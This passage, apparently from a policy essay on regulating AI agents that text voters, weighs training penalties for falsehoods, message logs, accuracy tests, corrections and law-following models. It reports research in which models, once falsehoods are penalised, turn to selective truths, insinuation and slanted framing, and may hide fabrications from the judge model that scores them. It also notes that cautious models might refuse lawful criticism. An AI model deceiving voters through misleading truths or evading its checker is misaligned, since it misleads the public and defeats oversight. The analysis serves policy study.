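| Selective truth: "She voted against the veterans' health bill in March," omitting her vote for a better one | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Insinuation: "Can we trust her with public money?" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Statement D, the harsh opinion | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The penalty makes training favour the selective truth over B, the false claim. The selective truth wins nearly as many votes and is lawful almost everywhere, but it still gives voters a misleading picture of the opponent.

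The change happens once λ exceeds B's advantage in votes divided by the checker's detection rate. In this example the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, but it would be 5 if the checker caught only one falsehood in ten. This is the same as Becker's condition, except that a vendor can make λ as large as it likes because λ isn't limited by anyone's ability to pay. A large λ should therefore remove most of the falsehoods that the checker recognises. But the formula penalises only detected falsehoods, so training may also favour false claims worded in ways the checker misses. El and Zou suggest using such checks during training but warn that no single check can catch every kind of bad behaviour.

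### Experiments on penalties and lawful deception

The closest test of such a penalty is in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026). They trained two small models as prosecutors in historical London trials, with the aim of persuading a simulated juror to convict. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easy to identify. When the models were scored only on how far they moved the juror's belief, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six with a sceptical juror.

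The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the score for each forbidden tactic that a judge model found, from a list of 11 that included fabrication, misrepresentation and threats. The number of forbidden tactics fell by 55 to 57 percent, but the models also gained less persuasive power from training. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, while distortion of the facts was harder to remove. The same judge model was used to set the penalty and measure the result, so a prosecutor that had learned to hide fabrications from it would have looked more honest. These counts also don't show whether the models turned to lawful insinuation.

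There is better evidence that models can mislead without lying. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. In about 15 percent of conversations, it did not argue for the theory. When it did, it still had 64 percent of its usual effect, partly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. The model was instructed to be accurate rather than trained to be, but the result shows that it can stay persuasive after dropping most of its false claims.

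Models also slant the truth when nobody asks them to. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations six true facts about a decision, half of them unfavourable to an institution's goal. When told the goal, the models still included almost 99 percent of both the favourable and the unfavourable facts. But all 12 described the facts in more favourable language, and 11 put the favourable ones significantly earlier. A fact-checker comparing the messages with the source facts would find little wrong.

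Training on human approval may make this worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an assistant before and after such training and found that selective truths did nearly twice as much harm afterward, more than any of the other three misleading tactics it measured. In El and Zou's election experiment, training changed a campaign message from praising a "defender of our Constitution" to opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it, which is opinion that no election law forbids.

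However, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders made false statements in 51 percent of conversations and misleading but technically true ones in only 37 percent. Models thus don't always use subtle deception more than outright falsehood, although a penalty for falsehoods would create an incentive to do so. Raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature they assessed. Wales could have similar trouble identifying misleading statements if its future law covers them.

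No published experiment appears to have trained a political agent with a penalty for falsehoods and then measured its lawful deception. The prediction that such an agent would shift to lawful deception is therefore well supported but not established.

### Message logs

A legislature could require vendors to keep every message and the list of recipients for, say, a year after the election. Investigators with one copy of B could then find the other 199 and tell an isolated error from a repeated one. If logs raised the chance of a penalty to 20 percent, even the $5,000 fine would cancel B's gain.

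Storing the logs costs almost nothing, since twenty thousand conversations of ten ordinary texts each take up about 32 megabytes. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the logs also record what voters said about their politics. Vendors could store voters' replies separately and release them only if a judge needed them to interpret a message.

Of the remedies considered here, a requirement to keep logs is perhaps the most likely to survive a constitutional challenge in the United States, since it doesn't make the campaign say anything or stop it from speaking. The law would still need to limit officials' access to the logs. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object first. A log law should therefore let the vendor challenge a request in court before handing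 over the logs.

### Accuracy tests before launch

A tester would ask the agent leading questions, including some about the opponent's record and the polling date, and a checker would compare the answers with official sources. This would probably catch C, the false voting day, and any version of B that the agent produces often. Rare errors are harder to catch. If a falsehood occurs once in a thousand conversations, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Software can play the voters and can also do much of the checking, as it did for nearly 96,000 claims in the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues.

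Legislators would have to choose the measure carefully. An agent that makes one false claim in ten is 90 percent accurate, but if it adds ten true and irrelevant claims, it becomes 95 percent accurate without correcting anything. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found a similar problem in a training method that rewarded true but irrelevant claims, where the reward rose as models added more of them. Counting false claims per conversation would avoid this problem. The vendor would also have to repeat the test after every round of training.

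In the United States, a duty to run the test and keep the results would be easier to defend than a rule that an agent must pass before it may talk to voters. Such a rule resembles a licence to speak, which courts call a prior restraint and almost always reject. A pass requirement limited to voting dates and places would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

### Public archives and corrections

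An archive of scripts would contain the opening texts, the agent's instructions and the campaign's approved material. It would expose a campaign that told its agent to lie, but it would miss the false statements in the running example, which are all in the replies. Adding the replies would require removing personal details from thousands of conversations and would show rivals which arguments work. A simpler alternative is a public phone number for testing the agent, although a dishonest vendor could run a better-behaved version on it.

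Requiring publication carries more constitutional risk than requiring private logs. In Washington Post v. McManus (2019), the Fourth Circuit blocked a Maryland law that made news sites publish details of the political advertisements they carried. The court stressed that the law burdened neutral platforms instead of political actors, so a state could argue that a law regulating campaigns and their vendors is different.

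A duty to correct would require the campaign to text everyone who received a statement that a court or regulator has found false. With logs, the campaign could reach the 200 recipients of B for a few dollars. In the conspiracy experiments, correcting the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 15 to 19 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, in a second AI conversation, and participants learned that the chatbot had misled them. A short text from the campaign two weeks later would probably lower belief less, and a correction of C sent after the polls close could not change any votes.

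South Australia and Poland order corrections. American courts are reluctant to force anyone to speak, and in Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974) the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. A state could instead reduce the damages for campaigns that quickly correct false statements, which would leave the choice to the campaign. An order to correct only wrong voting instructions would also be easier to defend.

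### Models built to obey the law

Developers could build agents that refuse to break the law, as an alternative to punishing people after the fact. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the laws that bind humans. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that agents should do so even when someone instructs them not to. The proposal gives agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights of their own. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this feature the proposal's central innovation.

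This would help most against deliberate misuse. A law-following agent would refuse if a campaign told it to send C to the opponent's supporters. Such refusals are technically possible. When Costello and colleagues told models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 tried to do so in only 21 percent of conversations, though Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 97 percent.

The running example is harder, because the agent doesn't recognise its own errors. Wei and colleagues found that the longer models were trained to persuade, the worse they became at spotting their own fabrications. Teaching them to spot fabrications almost perfectly did little to reduce their use of forbidden tactics. A law-following agent would also have to know which country's or state's law applies to each voter, and what a requirement of "knowledge" means when the speaker is a machine. It could still legally use selective truths,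 insinuation and statement D, and in most of the United States it could also send statement A.

The costs would fall mainly on developers, and cautious models might refuse some lawful criticism. A government probably could not require a model to refuse speech that the Constitution protects, so a legal mandate would add little to existing election law. Developers can voluntarily train models to refuse more, but a vendor that disliked the refusals could download a different model or remove the restraint with further training.

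### Small campaigns and partisan enforcement

Critics can object that these duties favour established candidates. If testing costs $10,000, it is a minor expense for a well-funded senator but may be more than a local challenger's entire texting budget. An agent may be the only way such a challenger can answer thousands of voters.

Placing the duties on vendors removes much of this burden. A vendor with 100 clients could spread the cost of a general test among them at $100 each, and each campaign would only have to add questions about its own race. Legislators could also exempt anyone who holds fewer than, say, 1,000 conversations, though they would have to stop large operators from splitting their work among many small committees. The objection remains strong for a campaign that builds its own agent or uses a vendor with few clients.

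Partisan enforcement is the more serious worry. An attorney general who demands a challenger's logs three weeks before the vote can damage the campaign even if they contain nothing unlawful. Rivals could also use AI to question an agent thousands of times and file a complaint about every doubtful answer. Ohio's experience shows that a complaint can hurt a campaign before anyone rules on it.

Duties that apply automatically are harder to abuse. Every vendor would keep the same logs and run the same test, and officials would need a judge's approval to see the logs before an election. A regulator could choose agents for inspection by lottery, so that no official decides whose messages to examine. Someone would still have to rule on what is false, and the safest way to limit that power is to check only claims that official records can settle. Such inspections would cover A and C but probably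 not B, which is harder to disprove.
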